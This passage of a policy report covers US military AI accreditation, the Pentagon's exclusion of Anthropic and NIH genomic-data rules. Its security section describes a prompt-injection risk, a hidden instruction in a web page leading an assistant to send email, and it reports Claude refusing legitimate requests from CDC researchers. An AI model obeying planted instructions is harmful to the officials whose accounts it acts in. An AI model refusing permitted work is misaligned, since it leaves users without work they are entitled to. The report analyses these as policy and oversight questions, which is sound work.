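The memo treats data similarly. The department's chief digital and AI office may direct the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose, consistent with security guidelines. The seven-day deadline for justifying a refusal applies only to that office's requests. The justification goes to Michael, who can remedy the problem himself or escalate it to the deputy secretary. Officials can still refuse a request if they have a good justification, but approving one requires no paperwork.

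Supporters could answer that the old incentives were just as lopsided. An official risked nothing by refusing access without good reason, but could lose her career over a leak if she granted it. This argument has some merit, and it is reasonable to ask people to explain a refusal. A fairer rule would require a short written reason for either decision, at least when a request covers secret or unusually broad data.

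The 30-day target for deploying new models adds to the pressure. The Department of War makes it a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. Priority AI projects must also report their deployment speed every month, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's briefing for contractors. ChatGPT Mil took 203 days from announcement to launch. That was the first approval of a whole service, so later model updates should be quicker, but reviewers would have to work very differently to meet a 30-day limit.

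### What the Pentagon agreed with eight companies

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, but not with Anthropic. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says the companies will provide resources to deploy their AI at IL6 and IL7 for "lawful operational use".

Press reports blurred the difference between an agreement to supply a service and an ATO. Breaking Defense described the companies' AI as approved for the classified networks, although a spokesperson told it that some companies were still finalising their contracts. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* said it was unclear whether all eight had full authorisation or some were on a faster path towards it. The Pentagon didn't answer DefenseScoop's questions.

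The announcements also didn't disclose payments or say when the models would be available. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* adds that it wasn't clear how the department planned to use them. Reports also disagree about what IL7 covers. DefenseScoop describes it as covering top secret information, while Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, writes that IL6 and IL7 both cover information only up to the secret level.

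By September some of the models were in use. Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work that had relied on Anthropic's models had moved to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that users of Maven, a military data-analysis system from Palantir, liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, much faster. Michael was in charge of the change and had reason to praise it, but his remarks indicate that at least two of the new models were running on classified systems.

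The terms of use remain unclear. Hegseth's January memo ordered officials to include "any lawful use" language in AI contracts within 180 days. In July, OpenAI said that its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Both can be true only if the department accepted exceptions to the memo's language, or if it interprets the three bans as covering only uses it already considers unlawful. Outsiders can't tell which without the contract text, and OpenAI would have very different amounts of control in the two cases.

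On 27 October Michael ordered a study of how commercial AI and cloud companies get onto classified networks. It will examine how suppliers obtain authorisation, accounts and network access, and whether the military departments and intelligence organisations could share one authorisation, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*. The study was due to begin by 26 November and may take a year. The department was therefore still working out a standard route for such companies six months after it announced the agreements.

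### GenAI.mil and its users

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and Hegseth emailed employees inviting them to try it (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). The Department of War said at the launch that every tool on the platform was certified for controlled unclassified information (CUI) at Impact Level 5 (IL5). ChatGPT and a government version of Grok were both added on the same day in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

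By the start of May, 1.3 million people had used the platform. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) puts the total at almost 1.7 million by 2 July, and MeriTalk reported "more than 1.7 million unique users" at the end of August. These figures are rounded, but growth seems to have slowed sharply over the summer. The count includes anyone who logged in once out of curiosity after Hegseth's email, so it is a poor measure of how many people rely on the platform.

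One official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent in September that he couldn't build agents on government systems, connect the platform to his inbox or reach it through an API (a connection that lets other software use the models). He estimated that he could do four hours' worth of government work in 20 minutes at home, using a version of Claude he paid for himself. His account seems to conflict with the Pentagon's claim that staff have deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. The likely explanation is that those agents run inside the platform, while he wanted one that could act in his email and other software.

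The restriction he complains about is also a security control. Gemini for Government can check its answers against Google Search, so one session may combine sensitive files with web pages written by strangers. A hidden instruction in one of those pages would do much more damage if the assistant could also send email from the official's account. Connecting the platform to each inbox is a separate decision from IL5 accreditation and deserves at least as much care.

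### Who decides in Australia and Britain

Under Australia's Information Security Manual, an organisation's own chief information security officer or a delegate can approve systems classified up to SECRET. TOP SECRET systems need approval from the head of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. Private assessors endorsed by the directorate can test systems up to SECRET and report their findings, but they cannot approve the systems.

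Britain's Ministry of Defence used to have security accreditors who approved systems. In 2023 it replaced them with an approach called Secure by Design, in which the senior official responsible for a programme carries its security risk for as long as the system is in use.

| | Who accepts the risk | Effect of higher secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The agency's authorizing official | Stricter controls, and an official with authority over that network |
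| Australia | The organisation's security chief, up to SECRET | A central agency decides on TOP SECRET systems |
| British Ministry of Defence | The senior official responsible for the programme | The same official keeps the risk, under stricter rules |

The British approach suits software that changes constantly, because the responsible official can't treat security as finished once she has a certificate. But she is also under pressure to deliver the programme on time. An American authorizing official is usually somewhat further from the project, though she often works for the same organisation and will hear the same complaints about delay. Australia makes the decision centrally, which gives it the most independence of the three, but it would be hard to do this for every chatbot update on a less secret network.

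### When the model changes after approval

The most common objection to this whole system is that it approves a fixed thing, while a commercial model keeps changing:

1. An assessor tests one version of a model in one setting.
2. The supplier later replaces that version, and the new one may behave differently.
3. The test results describe only the old version.
4. So the original approval is no longer a good reason to trust the system.

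If a supplier released a new version every month, a three-year authorisation could cover 36 versions, only one of which the assessor had tested. Replacing a model can make a system much easier or harder to attack, since attack success rates in Gray Swan's hijacking competition varied seventeen-fold between models. Users of GenAI.mil can now choose between models from three suppliers.

Defenders of the ATO can say that it was never meant to be a one-time approval, since the framework requires monitoring for as long as the system runs and a significant change should trigger a new assessment. FedRAMP also adds duties for services that already have a certificate. Doubleday reports in *FedRAMP pushes new cyber vulnerability rules to keep pace with AI* that in November 2026 FedRAMP was requiring these services to adopt new practices for dealing with software vulnerabilities, because AI helps attackers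 exploit unpatched bugs faster.

That answers the objection for the servers and accounts around the model, where monitoring tools are mature, but it is much less convincing for the model itself. A new version can leave every password, log and network connection unchanged, so the system owner may not consider it a significant change. Freezing the approved version would solve this, but staff would miss improvements in security and usefulness, and the Pentagon's 30-day target rules it out.

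Monitoring also depends on people doing it. In October 2026 the GAO published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, covering uses such as identifying targets and processing surveillance. Three of the ten officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, and ten officials can't represent 300 projects. The staffing figures are stronger evidence of a problem. The division that teaches the department's responsible AI guidelines was allowed to hire ten people in 2023, but had filled only three of those posts in February 2026.

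### Authorization that changes with the evidence

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, November 2026) proposes tying an agent's permissions directly to the current evidence about it. The person or organisation in charge sets a ceiling on what the agent may ever do, and its permissions at any given moment can be anything up to that ceiling.

A piece of evidence e, such as a test report, counts at time t only if

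Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, X<sub>t</sub>),

where X<sub>t</sub> is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. A report is valid if it is genuine and hasn't expired. It is applicable if the conditions it assumed still hold. The evidence that passes both tests supports claims about the agent, and a policy turns those claims into permissions A<sub>t</sub> that satisfy

A<sub>t</sub> ⪯ A<sub>max</sub>.

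Here A<sub>max</sub> is the ceiling, and ⪯ means "no more permissive in any respect". Some sets of permissions can't be ranked this way. For example, if an agent is allowed to trade larger sums but in fewer markets, its new permissions are looser in one respect and tighter in another.

Suppose a military office lets an agent draft unclassified email, and lets it send the email only if fewer than 1% of hijacking attempts succeed in tests. Against the first version of the model, 2 of 1,000 attempts succeed, so the agent may send. When the supplier installs a second version, the old test report is still genuine but doesn't cover the new version, so the agent automatically goes back to only drafting. It may send again if 4 of 1,000 attempts succeed against the new version, but not if 30 do.

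An agent's permissions can also shrink when the agent itself hasn't changed. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent tested in calm markets. A severe disruption makes those tests inapplicable, so the system might lower the agent's limits, require human approval for each trade, or let it only make recommendations.

Another problem is that permissions may change while an action waits in a queue. Shajari gives each state of the agent's authority a number, called an epoch. If the system approves an order in epoch 41 and the agent's trading limit then falls, the epoch becomes 42. A checkpoint just before the order takes effect rejects the order because it has the old number. The system can then consider the order again under the new limit.

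Shajari acknowledges that many of these parts already exist, including permissions that respond to changing conditions and checks made when an agent acts. The main addition is an explicit chain from evidence to claims to permissions, which would let an auditor see why an agent was allowed to do something on a particular day.

Testing so far is limited to a trading prototype, which Shajari ran through scripted scenarios with a simulated broker. The prototype had to refuse actions that nobody had allowed, reduce and restore permissions as the evidence changed, ignore changes that didn't matter, and reject out-of-date orders. Such tests can confirm that software does what its author intended in the situations the author thought of, but they can't show how it would work on a real network. Shajari claims evidence for one domain only. The prototype rejected old orders at a local checkpoint. The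 study didn't evaluate stronger protection against last-moment changes, which would depend on the system that carries out the order.

The method also fails if the system doesn't detect a change. If a supplier updated its model without saying so, the old evidence would still appear to apply. A contract could require notice of every update, and the system could check the model's version before each session, though a hosted service might report the same version name for two different models.

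An authorizing official could use this alongside an ATO. She would set the agent's maximum permissions, and the evidence would determine how much of that access the agent could use each day. She would still have to choose the thresholds, such as the 1% in the email example, without an agreed standard. Staff would also have to retest agents soon after every update, or the agents would spend much of their time with reduced permissions and users would complain. With monthly updates and more than 300 AI projects, the Pentagon could face over 3,600 rounds of testing a year. Automation and shared results would reduce that number considerably, but the department would still need many more people who know how to test a model.

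## How governments ban AI products or suppliers

Governments can ban an AI product from every device they own or exclude a supplier from their contracts. These measures are broader than refusing an authorization to operate, which keeps one system off one network, though officials elsewhere may still approve it.

Suppose the ministry that runs the benefits office distrusted the company that makes the clerk's assistant. It could refuse to approve the assistant, which would keep it off the office's network. It could ban the product, which would remove the assistant from every ministry laptop but still allow the ministry to buy the company's other software. Or it could exclude the supplier, in which case it would stop buying anything from the company and might also forbid the firm that runs its payroll to use the company's models for that work.

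### Three bans on government devices

| Product | Who acted | Stated reason | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February 2025 | Australia's Department of Home Affairs | Unacceptable security risk | DeepSeek's products, apps and web services on federal government systems and devices |
| Built-in AI features, February 2026 | The European Parliament's IT service | It couldn't guarantee the security of data that some features send to outside cloud services | Writing, summarising and assistant features on work devices, but not ordinary email or calendars |
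| OpenClaw, March 2026 | Chinese authorities, in notices to state bodies | Security risks, including data leaks | Office computers in government agencies and state-owned companies, including large banks |

DeepSeek is a Chinese developer whose chatbot stores users' data on servers in China. A public servant who pastes a draft policy into the chatbot gives the text to a company that must obey Chinese law. But DeepSeek also publishes its models for anyone to download, and an agency that ran a copy on its own closed servers would send nothing to China. Concern about data is therefore a much stronger reason to ban the chatbot than to ban every copy of the model. To justify the wider ban, a government would have to argue that the developer may have trained hidden faults or biases into the model.

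The European Parliament's IT staff switched the features off while they worked out how much data was leaving the devices, so they could easily switch them back on if the answer was reassuring. The Parliament didn't accuse any supplier of wrongdoing.

The exact limits China placed on OpenClaw, an open-source agent runtime with more than 100 catalogued vulnerabilities, are unclear because the authorities didn't publish the notices. Press reports suggest that some workplaces banned the agent outright, while others only required staff to report it or ask first. The concern was the agent's wide access to the computer it runs on, which would be a problem regardless of who wrote the software.

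Unlike these bans, the ban on Anthropic that the US defence secretary announced in February 2026 stopped private companies from doing business with the supplier.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified US government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that a Pentagon agency gave the company a top secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. Claude received authorisation for Impact Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025, and a month later the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

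From March 2025, the department used versions of Claude called Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's terms for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding.

In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

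The department held that the military, not a company, decides how to fight within the law. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply what national security requires.

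Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth wrote that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to answer customer emails. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed such an order.

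On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under both 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress passed in 2010 for military systems, and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls the designation under section 3252 unprecedented.

Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic, gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that the risk increased when the company insisted on terms that allowed less than the law does, and again when it asked for a role in approving operations. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and its questions about the use of Claude during active military operations.

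Anthropic sued on 9 March, challenging each designation in a different court. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports that the appeals judges expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm, but considered this less serious than having a court manage how the military obtains AI during a conflict. For the time being, Anthropic was excluded from Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies.

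### Two rulings on the same facts

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (FASCSA) |
| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Hostile intent | Required | Not required |
| Main evidence | Anthropic can't reach deployed models, and officials kept negotiating with it | Claude had refused government users' requests, and the two sides had disputed its use in an operation |
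| Missed procedure | Invalidated the designation | Harmless |
| Free speech | The government retaliated for public criticism | The government responded to a refused contract term |
| Dissent | None, as one judge decided the case | Judge Henderson would have required malicious intent |
| Result | Struck down, with a permanent ban on enforcing it | Upheld by two votes to one |

#### What counts as a supply chain risk

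Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system to spy on it or degrade it. Judge Lin concluded that Congress was concerned with covert acts and hacks, not openly stated positions on contract terms, and that a supplier did not become an adversary by refusing to change its position.

FASCSA refers to "any person" instead of "an adversary", and its list of acts ends with "or otherwise manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. In its later petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic said the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so the company's reasons for the training didn't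 matter.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress passed FASCSA to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and that the law didn't cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree "to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports.

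The wording of FASCSA gives each side some support. Sabotage is deliberate, and the law mentions malice when it refers to unwanted functions, so "manipulate" might also mean something hostile. But the same list includes extracting data, which a supplier could do for an innocent reason. The main drawback of the majority's reading is its breadth, since every developer arranges and controls how its model behaves. Almost the only limit left is whether the result could deny or disrupt something the government needs.

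Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority accepted that section 3252, the older law, might require a bad motive, and that Anthropic had none. The D.C. Circuit didn't say that Judge Lin had misread section 3252. The two rulings interpret different statutes, and their interpretations are compatible.

#### The evidence about Claude

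Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In sworn statements that the government didn't rebut, Anthropic answered that once the department has installed a Claude model, the company can't see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the department and its cloud providers test before they install it.

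The government then dropped the claim about interference during an operation and argued that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. Judge Lin replied that any software supplier could try that, and that the department decides when to install a new version. She found nothing to suggest that Anthropic in particular would do it.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the D.C. Circuit majority found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also relied on Claude's refusal of some requests from researchers at a government agency, and on Anthropic's dispute over whether its terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. Judge Katsas concluded that the department could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" running on Claude might "fail to engage".

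Judge Lin gave a different account of what appear to be the same incidents. The researchers worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation began when an Anthropic executive raised questions with a contractor about a use of Claude. Nobody at Anthropic tried to stop it, and Amodei told the department before the ban that the company had no objection to that use.

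The incident with the disease researchers shows that safety training can block legitimate government work, but it is weak evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic built partly to avoid such refusals. The second incident is also weak evidence, although a commander might reasonably dislike having a supplier ask questions during an operation.

The courts also required different amounts of proof. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The majority then asked only whether his decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because the case involved national security. Judge Lin said she would also defer to the government on security, but required a specific reason to suspect sabotage.

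Judge Lin gave a good deal of weight to two things officials did, because she thought nobody who truly feared sabotage would do either. Michael emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, to say "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model the company was offering for cyber defence.

The government told Judge Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter its model whatever the contract said. A defender of the government could explain Michael's email by saying that a supplier may be a risk while the terms are unsettled and acceptable once it signs. That explanation doesn't fit well with what the government told the judge, because a signature wouldn't have removed the concern it described.

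#### Missed procedure

Before using section 3252, the secretary must determine in writing that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available, and must tell Congress which ones he considered. The department's rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth asserted in his letters to Congress that nothing less intrusive would work, but he didn't discuss alternatives. Michael wrote the risk assessment, although his job is research and engineering.

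Judge Lin held that these failures weren't harmless, because Hegseth might have changed his mind if he had received better information. She also found that the government violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. Unless there is an emergency, the government must tell a domestic company what it is accused of and let it respond before imposing this kind of penalty. Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about remote access in a single letter.

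Under FASCSA, Hegseth had declared an urgent national security interest and acted immediately. Mondaq reports that the D.C. Circuit found the department had not followed the law's advance notice procedures, but treated this as harmless error, meaning it wouldn't have changed the outcome. The majority also accepted that no less restrictive measure would have met the security concern. It rejected the due process claim because the department notified Anthropic promptly and let the company contest the decision afterwards. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that Anthropic had the government's answer to its request for reconsideration by 4 June, three months after the ban took effect.

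The harmless error rule makes sense when an agency sends a form to the wrong office. It works less well when the agency fails to hold a hearing, because the more determined an official is to act, the easier it is to say that a hearing would have made no difference.

#### Free speech

The First Amendment prohibits the government from punishing people for criticising it. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. Both courts accepted that Anthropic's speech was protected, but they disagreed about whether it caused the ban.

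Judge Lin pointed to Hegseth's announcement, which condemned Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and to Michael's memo, which listed the company's statements to the press among the reasons the risk had grown. The department had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for two years without calling them a danger, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a term the department considered essential.

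Amodei refused the term and criticised it in the same statement, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right. The department had a reason unrelated to the press to raise the issue early in 2026, because Hegseth's January strategy had required the "any lawful use" wording in all AI contracts. That supports the D.C. Circuit's finding. But a purely contractual dispute doesn't explain why the memo counted press statements as a security risk, or why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from companies' private business. These findings about motive are very hard to reconcile, unlike the two definitions of supply chain risk.

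Judge Lin accepted only some of Anthropic's arguments. She rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for several agencies that had taken no action or only temporary steps. Her order also leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by lawful means.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either with the same three judges or with the full court (*en banc*). The company argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. It also said the ruling conflicted with the court's earlier decisions on due process and the majority had ignored direct evidence of retaliation.

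A week later, former CIA director Leon Panetta supported the request in a court brief, along with other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports their claims that Anthropic's position strengthens the US government's lead in AI and agrees with Catholic teaching. Their support doesn't settle what Congress meant by "manipulate", although the former officials know how the government uses technology.

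The government has consistently said that it needs full access to any model inside its sensitive systems. After the April ruling, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that military authority and operational control belong to the president and the department, "not a tech company". On 18 November the administration urged the full court to refuse a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The rehearing request was still pending then, and the FASCSA designation remained in force.

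Lawyers writing in the National Law Review say the ruling may extend FASCSA to any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with the government's operational needs.

### Removing a model that is already in use

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks. He also ordered staff to take them off procurement lists and write the prohibition into current and future contracts. The 180 days would have ended on 1 September, but Mondaq gives the department's final deadline as 30 September. By then, according to Michael, most of the classified work done with Claude had moved to other suppliers.

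Some removals took only hours. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on USAi immediately, and the Department of Homeland Security told staff to block Anthropic's tools at the firewall. These agencies were mostly cutting off access to a chatbot that people opened in a browser.

A model built into another product takes much longer to replace. Suppose a contractor's software uses Claude to summarise intelligence reports. The contractor would have to:

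1. find every place where the software calls Claude, including calls made by a subcontractor's component;
2. choose another model and connect it;
3. rewrite the standing instructions, since a different model may respond differently to the same wording;
4. test the summaries again on realistic reports;
5. ask the authorizing official whether the change requires a new assessment;
6. retrain the analysts and then cut off the old model's credentials.

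Removing Claude also leaves in place the work people did with it. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained "Anthropic-assisted work product". If a contractor's programmer used Claude to write part of a logistics system, the code would keep running without the model. Forcing the contractor to rewrite it would be expensive and do little for security if the code had already passed review.

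Contractors' legal duty is narrower than Hegseth's announcement suggested. According to Mondaq, a contractor must remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer directs it to in writing, and only from work on the contract in question. It may still use Claude for unrelated commercial work, but should keep records showing that this work is separate. It must also make a "reasonable inquiry" before telling the government that its contract work contains no banned products.

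Steptoe noted on 19 October that the department still hadn't posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contracting database, which it must do to apply the ban broadly. The department had also suggested that contractors couldn't use the products on certain systems even for work outside their contracts, a restriction that may exceed its powers under FASCSA.

Anthropic pointed out that the department had called Claude an urgent danger while requiring the company to supply it for up to six more months. The phase-out was a strange choice if officials feared hidden sabotage, but a sensible one if they feared that Claude would refuse certain tasks. Commanders could avoid those tasks while staff installed a replacement, and removing Claude suddenly might have done more harm than keeping it until then.

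### Whether a supplier's own limits are a security risk

The government's side of the argument can be put like this:

1. The military must be able to rely on a system for any lawful task it may need.
2. A developer that objects to some lawful tasks has a reason to train its model to refuse them.
3. The military may discover such a refusal only when it is depending on the system.
4. A refusal in the middle of an operation can cost lives.
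5. So the developer's limits are a security risk, whatever its motives.

Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit, defends this view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He writes that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. For example, an officer facing an incoming attack can't wait for a call to the supplier, but Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

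Anthropic's supporters can reply:

1. A buyer that knows about a limit can test for it, plan around it or choose another supplier.
2. Anthropic disclosed its two limits, and the department worked under them for two years.
3. Keeping a model away from tasks it can't do reliably prevents harm.
4. So a disclosed limit may be a reason not to buy a product, but it isn't evidence that the supplier endangers the buyer's systems.

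The government's third premise depends on how well testing works. By the 3/n rule, if testers tried 3,000 realistic requests and saw no refusals, they could be 95% confident that the true refusal rate was below 0.1%. That is reassuring for common tasks, but it is weak evidence about a rare wartime request that nobody thought to test. A contract can't rule out refusals either, because a model's general safety training may still make it refuse something after its developer has accepted "all lawful uses". Claude refused the disease researchers' requests even though they had nothing to do with surveillance or autonomous weapons. The department therefore has to test every supplier's models for refusals.

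However, the second premise is only partly true. Anthropic disclosed what its contract prohibited, but a buyer can't read a model's weights to see everything the developer trained it to avoid. The third premise also supports the limit on lethal autonomous warfare better than the limit on mass surveillance. Amodei objected to lethal autonomous warfare mainly on grounds of reliability, on which a manufacturer has relevant expertise. His objection to mass surveillance was largely about what the law should allow, and the department could fairly answer that Congress and the courts should decide that.

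A supplier's limits can therefore be an operational risk, and a military that needs the prohibited uses has good reason to buy another product. Whether it also needs to designate the supplier depends on what ordinary purchasing rules can do. The department told Judge Lin that those rules wouldn't stop Anthropic from working as a subcontractor. She cited a regulation that bars contractors from giving subcontracts above $45,000 to companies the government has formally excluded. But the regulation exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include a standard version of Claude, so the department's concern has some merit, even though Michael's memo never mentioned it. The department could address much of the problem by listing in each contract the models it won't accept.

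The D.C. Circuit's reading could also apply to suppliers the Pentagon currently likes. The limits OpenAI says are in its Pentagon contracts sound very close to the two Anthropic wanted, although the companies' terms may differ in who interprets the limits or how the developer enforces them. If OpenAI trained its models to respect those limits and the department later decided it needed the prohibited uses, the department could call OpenAI a supply chain risk on the same reasoning.

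## Access to health, genetic and other restricted research data

A university may have no right to let an AI product read heart patients' genomes, even if no government has banned the product. The patients agreed only to certain kinds of research, and a genome can identify a person and reveal facts about her relatives. The institutions that hold such data therefore decide who may use it and for what purpose, even though it isn't classified and hundreds of scientists may already be studying it.

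The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, runs one of the largest systems for making these decisions. GAO's *Human Genomic Data* (2025), an audit for Congress, counts 28 NIH-supported repositories of genetic data about individuals, of which 21 restrict access.

### An application for genetic data

A cardiologist who wants to train a model to predict heart failure from patients' genomes can apply for data through dbGaP, NIH's database of genetic and health data. According to NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*, she must be a permanent employee at about the level of a professor, or a senior researcher with similar responsibilities. Students and postdoctoral researchers may work on the data under her supervision but can't apply themselves.

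A researcher applying for restricted data through NIH describes her project in one or two paragraphs, which NIH posts publicly, and names her university's IT director. If she wants to use a cloud service, she may also have to name the provider and explain what it will do. A collaborator at another university must apply separately.

The application then goes to her university's signing official, who can legally bind the university. By signing, he confirms that the university has followed the relevant laws and its own policies, including getting ethics approval where the dataset requires it. Since January 2025, applicants have also had to attest that the university's computers meet NIST SP 800-171, a federal security standard for controlled unclassified information. COGR, an association of research universities, says this standard is much stricter than NIH's earlier guidance.

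Next, a data access committee reviews the application. It mainly checks whether the project fits the limits on the dataset's use, many of which come from the participants' consent forms. If the participants agreed only to research on heart disease, the committee should refuse a project on intelligence. It may ask for more information if the purpose is unclear or the results could stigmatise a group. Some of the most common reasons for rejection are clerical, such as an applicant naming herself as the IT director.

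Approval lasts one year and covers only the stated project. The cardiologist may not try to identify participants, sell the data or pass it to anyone outside the approved group. She must report a breach within 24 hours and send a detailed account within three business days of notifying the committee. When the project ends, she must destroy the data and everything derived from it, except for the minimum she may need to support her published results, which must be encrypted. If she breaks the terms, NIH can immediately cut off access to all its controlled genetic data.

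Penalties are uncommon. NIH received about 47,200 requests in the 2023 fiscal year and approved around 78%. According to GAO, NIH confirmed 40 violations between July 2018 and May 2024, and its committees imposed penalties in eight cases. Ten of the 40 were only failures to cite an NIH database. NIH found the violations through researchers' own reports, routine progress updates and whistleblowers. It didn't proactively audit measures such as encryption, so there may have been more than 40.

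### NIH's rule on generative AI

NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (March 2025) explains how these terms apply to generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other data. It bars researchers from putting controlled data into public AI tools, through prompts or in any other way, and classes a generative model trained on the data, including its parameters (weights), as a "Data Derivative".

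The cardiologist may still train her model if NIH approves that use. She may share it only with collaborators who are also approved users, and she must delete it when she closes the project. To keep using it, she can apply to renew the project.

NIH presented these limits as temporary. Two months later, its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) asked researchers how to prevent leaks while encouraging innovation. NIH has apparently not replaced the March rule.

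A draft policy that NIH (2025) published in December would require controlled access for eleven types of data about people, including genomes, personal health data and scans of the face or head. The eleven types don't include trained models. The draft was still under consideration in mid-November 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's list of policy changes. In comments on the draft, AMIA (2026), the American Medical Informatics Association, objected to rigid categories of data and to security rules that burden poorer institutions. It also asked NIH to explicitly support reproducible AI development inside controlled environments.

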